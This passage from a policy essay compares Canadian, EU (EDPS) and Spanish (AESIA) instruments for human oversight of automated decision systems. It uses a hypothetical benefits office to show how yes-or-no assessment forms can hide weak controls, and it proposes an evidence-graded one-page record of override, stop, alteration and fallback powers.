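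According to the Government of Canada, carrying out the measures the directive prescribes for a level doesn't change that level; only a new assessment can. This is sensible, since otherwise a department could use a safeguard to argue that it no longer needed the safeguard. The mitigation questions partly undermine this principle because they are part of the assessment and so can affect the level. If some of the office's 62 points came from having caseworkers review claims, those points could help remove the requirement that caseworkers decide the claims.

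A better rule would use the raw score to decide whether a person must make the final decision, and let the deduction affect only approval and outside review. A department that wanted to replace human decisions with selective checks could apply for an exception by submitting test results that show its plan would leave fewer errors.

### Checklists without scores

The EDPS's May 2026 checklist avoids these problems because it has no score. EU institutions can use its roughly 40 tick boxes to assess themselves, and the EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal test of compliance.

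Its boldest item is "stop-the-line" authority, a term from car factories where workers can halt the assembly line. It calls for a formal mechanism that lets operators pause or halt the entire system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic problem. This goes further than a stop button that only a supervisor may press. Requiring only suspicion suits caseworkers, who may see the same strange refusal three times in a morning but can't know its cause.

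A written promise of no reprisals is hard to check. The assessor could find the last few people who halted the system, or asked to, and look at what happened to their shifts and performance reviews. If nobody has ever halted it or asked to, the assessor could survey caseworkers anonymously about what they think would happen to someone who did.

The checklist also recommends measuring how often staff detect errors and how often they override the system, and it advises against using a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly. Both recommendations are reasonable, but together they give managers a reason to prefer a low override rate, which may only mean that caseworkers have stopped checking the system's output. The rate of detected errors is harder to misread if the office plants errors and counts how many of them staff detect.

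Some items take a lot of staff time. The checklist gives sampling 10% of decision logs as an example. For the benefits office, that is 100 claims a day. Rechecking them against the original documents, at 12 minutes each, would take 20 of the office's 60 staff hours. An office could truthfully tick this box after glancing at 100 log entries, but it would learn much less than from checking ten properly.

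Spain's AI supervisory agency is more prescriptive in its guideline on human oversight under the AI Act (AESIA, 2025). One of the guideline's two main examples is a system that proposes amounts of aid for families. The guideline, which is not binding, recommends that a public official validate each proposal before it takes effect. It also discourages reviewing high-risk decisions only afterwards, because some harm is hard to reverse. This advice would count against the version of the benefits office in which refusals go out after an hour unless somebody objects.

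AESIA acknowledges that people often cannot intervene in every action when volumes are high, but it still usually recommends that they do so for high-risk systems. It sets no minimum time per case, so an office could follow the recommendation with ten caseworkers for 1,000 claims, even though the official described in the guideline is supposed to consider the family's economic and social circumstances.

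The system should record both its proposal and the official's final decision. Without both, nobody can calculate an override rate or find the overrides to re-examine.

AESIA also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether staff notice. It would allow this only in test environments, since a deliberate error in live work could become a real one. The EDPS is less strict and accepts regular tests that don't affect individuals or impair operators' performance. Tests in live work are more informative, and using invented claimants largely removes the risk AESIA raises.

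The instruments cover the four powers unevenly:

| Power | Canada's 2023 directive and 2024 proposal | EDPS checklist | AESIA guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Proposal: people can override at every level, and departments record it | Job descriptions state the power; the organisation records and analyses its use | The system records its proposal and the person's decision |
| Stop | No express requirement | Operators can halt the system without reprisal | A mechanism for immediate deactivation |
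| Alteration | Departments update the assessment when function or scope changes | Organisations reconsider oversight after an update | Staff pay special attention to new versions |
| Fallback | 2023 text: continuity plans at higher levels | Tests of operators' decisions without the system | A business continuity plan |

None of them covers how many cases an office could decide in a day without its system. The EDPS comes closest by recommending periodic tests of how operators decide unaided. But even if ten caseworkers all pass such a test, they can decide only 120 of the office's 1,000 claims.

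### What a completed form can hide

Departments fill in Canada's assessment for their own systems. The Government of Canada tells them to be ready to provide documentary evidence on request, where applicable, so an answer can stand for years without anyone asking for proof. Departments complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. Their first answers about safeguards therefore describe plans, and somebody has to check whether the finished system includes those safeguards.

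The 2023 directive required at least one outside expert to review each system above Level I, and at least two for each system at Level IV. According to the Government of Canada (2025), the review covers the assessment and its supporting documents, including whether they are technically sound. An expert could therefore review an excellent override policy without seeing a caseworker use it.

The department also vets its own reviewers. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers should disclose conflicts of interest, which may include payment for the review, and the department must assess and mitigate them. Publishing the review, or at least a plain-language summary, gives outsiders some chance to object, but the review would be more convincing if another body chose the expert.

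Under Canada's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. For a mitigation question this is cautious, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For a risk question, however, it gives the department a lower risk score for not knowing the answer. If the benefits office didn't know the answers to risk questions worth six points, its raw score would fall from 90 to 84, just under 50%, and it would drop to Level II without any mitigation. An unknown risk should get the highest score until the department finds out the answer.

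Yes-or-no answers have a different weakness, because very different levels of control can produce the same answer. Poland's employment counsellors changed 0.58% of job seekers' categories, and they could truthfully have ticked a box for "staff can override". So could both of the hypothetical offices that override 5% of recommendations, although the overrides remove most of the system's errors in one office and nearly double them in the other.

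Documents don't show whether human control works either. AESIA lists 32 documents that organisations may need to keep, consisting of requirements, manuals and descriptions of governance. The list includes a description of how to interrupt the system but no record of anyone interrupting it, so an organisation could complete the whole file before it has ever practised stopping the system.

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) warns of a gap between the impacts assessments measure and the harms people experience. For the benefits office, a measured impact might be "moderate effect on economic interests", while the harm is that someone can't pay this month's rent. The office can narrow the gap by attaching a few anonymised appeals to its assessment, so that whoever approves the system sees how its errors affect people.

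### What Canada's AI register leaves out

The public gets even less information than the assessors do. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that departments use 86% of them internally, for efficiency. The entries cover details such as each system's capabilities, developer and data, but the researchers argue that the register systematically obscures the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that people need to operate the systems. In their view, it presents AI as reliable equipment rather than as part of decisions that someone might contest.

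The study coded the register's descriptions of the systems and did not audit the systems themselves. An entry that doesn't mention human discretion therefore shows only that the public can't tell from the register whether officers have it. One researcher did the initial coding and refined it with three colleagues, and the team deliberately did not calculate how consistently different people would apply the codes.

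The omission may not matter much for many entries. A tool that helps staff search their own files doesn't need an override rate. But the label "internal" doesn't reliably show that a system is harmless. Canada's scope guide treats a summary that helps an officer decide someone's eligibility as partial automation, even if no client sees it.

The Government of Canada described the register at its launch as a "minimum viable product", an early version meant to attract feedback. Officials assembled it from existing sources, such as impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. The register's gaps are partly due to gaps in those sources, so adding a text box won't be enough. Departments first have to collect the information. The next version could then list who can override the system, who can stop it, how long the department can work without it, and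 when staff last tested each of these.

### A one-page record

An office can avoid many of these weaknesses by recording its evidence for each power instead of a yes or no. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to compare national policies. It scores each item on an ordered scale, ties the score to the provision that supports it and notes where evidence is missing. It doesn't treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance.

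For the benefits office, four grades are enough:

- 0: no evidence;
- 1: a written rule, permission or contract term;
- 2: a trial on a small scale or on a test copy;
- 3: a measured result from normal working conditions in the past year.

The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the strength of the control. The office should therefore also set a standard for each power before it sees the results. The standards below are only examples. The top of the page should give the system's exact version, the date, and the names of the people who hold each power and their deputies.

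| Power | What the office has to show | Latest evidence | Grade | Standard | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Caseworkers open the relevant document before signing | They opened it in 120 of 200 test claims | 3 | 90% | No |
| Override | Corrections reach the payment file | 46 of 200 planted errors did | 3 | 50% | No |
| Stop | The supervisor can halt recommendations and letters | Recommendations ceased 44 minutes after the alarm, and letters after 85 | 3 | 30 minutes for both | No |
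| Alteration | Staff can go back to the previous version | The contract requires the provider to keep it; nobody has tried going back | 1 | One hour | Unknown |
| Fallback | Every urgent claimant gets a decision or money | Two caseworkers decided 24 claims in a day; nobody has tried provisional payments | 2 | All 200 a day | Unknown |

On a yes-or-no form, this office could truthfully answer that its caseworkers can override the system, that its supervisor can stop it, and that the office has a right to the old version and a fallback plan. But the record shows three failures and two gaps. It also includes next steps for the director, such as arranging a way to recall letters from the printing contractor and spending a morning restoring the old version.

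The office shouldn't add the grades together. A total of 12 out of 15 would look respectable, although the office meets none of its standards. Adding would also let a well-tested stop procedure make up for an untested fallback, when a supervisor may hesitate to stop the system without a tested fallback.

Someone from outside the benefits service should check the page once a year. The checker should choose a row on the day, ask for the raw logs behind it and watch staff repeat part of the test. If the office knew the row in advance, it could rehearse only that one.

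The record also needs an expiry date, and some changes to the system should make it expire sooner. Canada's scope guide is a good starting point. It requires departments to verify compliance again after a system gains new analytical capabilities, serves different clients or supports another service, but exempts security patches, routine maintenance and a simple move to another host. The benefits office should still redo its fallback row after even a simple move, because the new host may also run the standby system.
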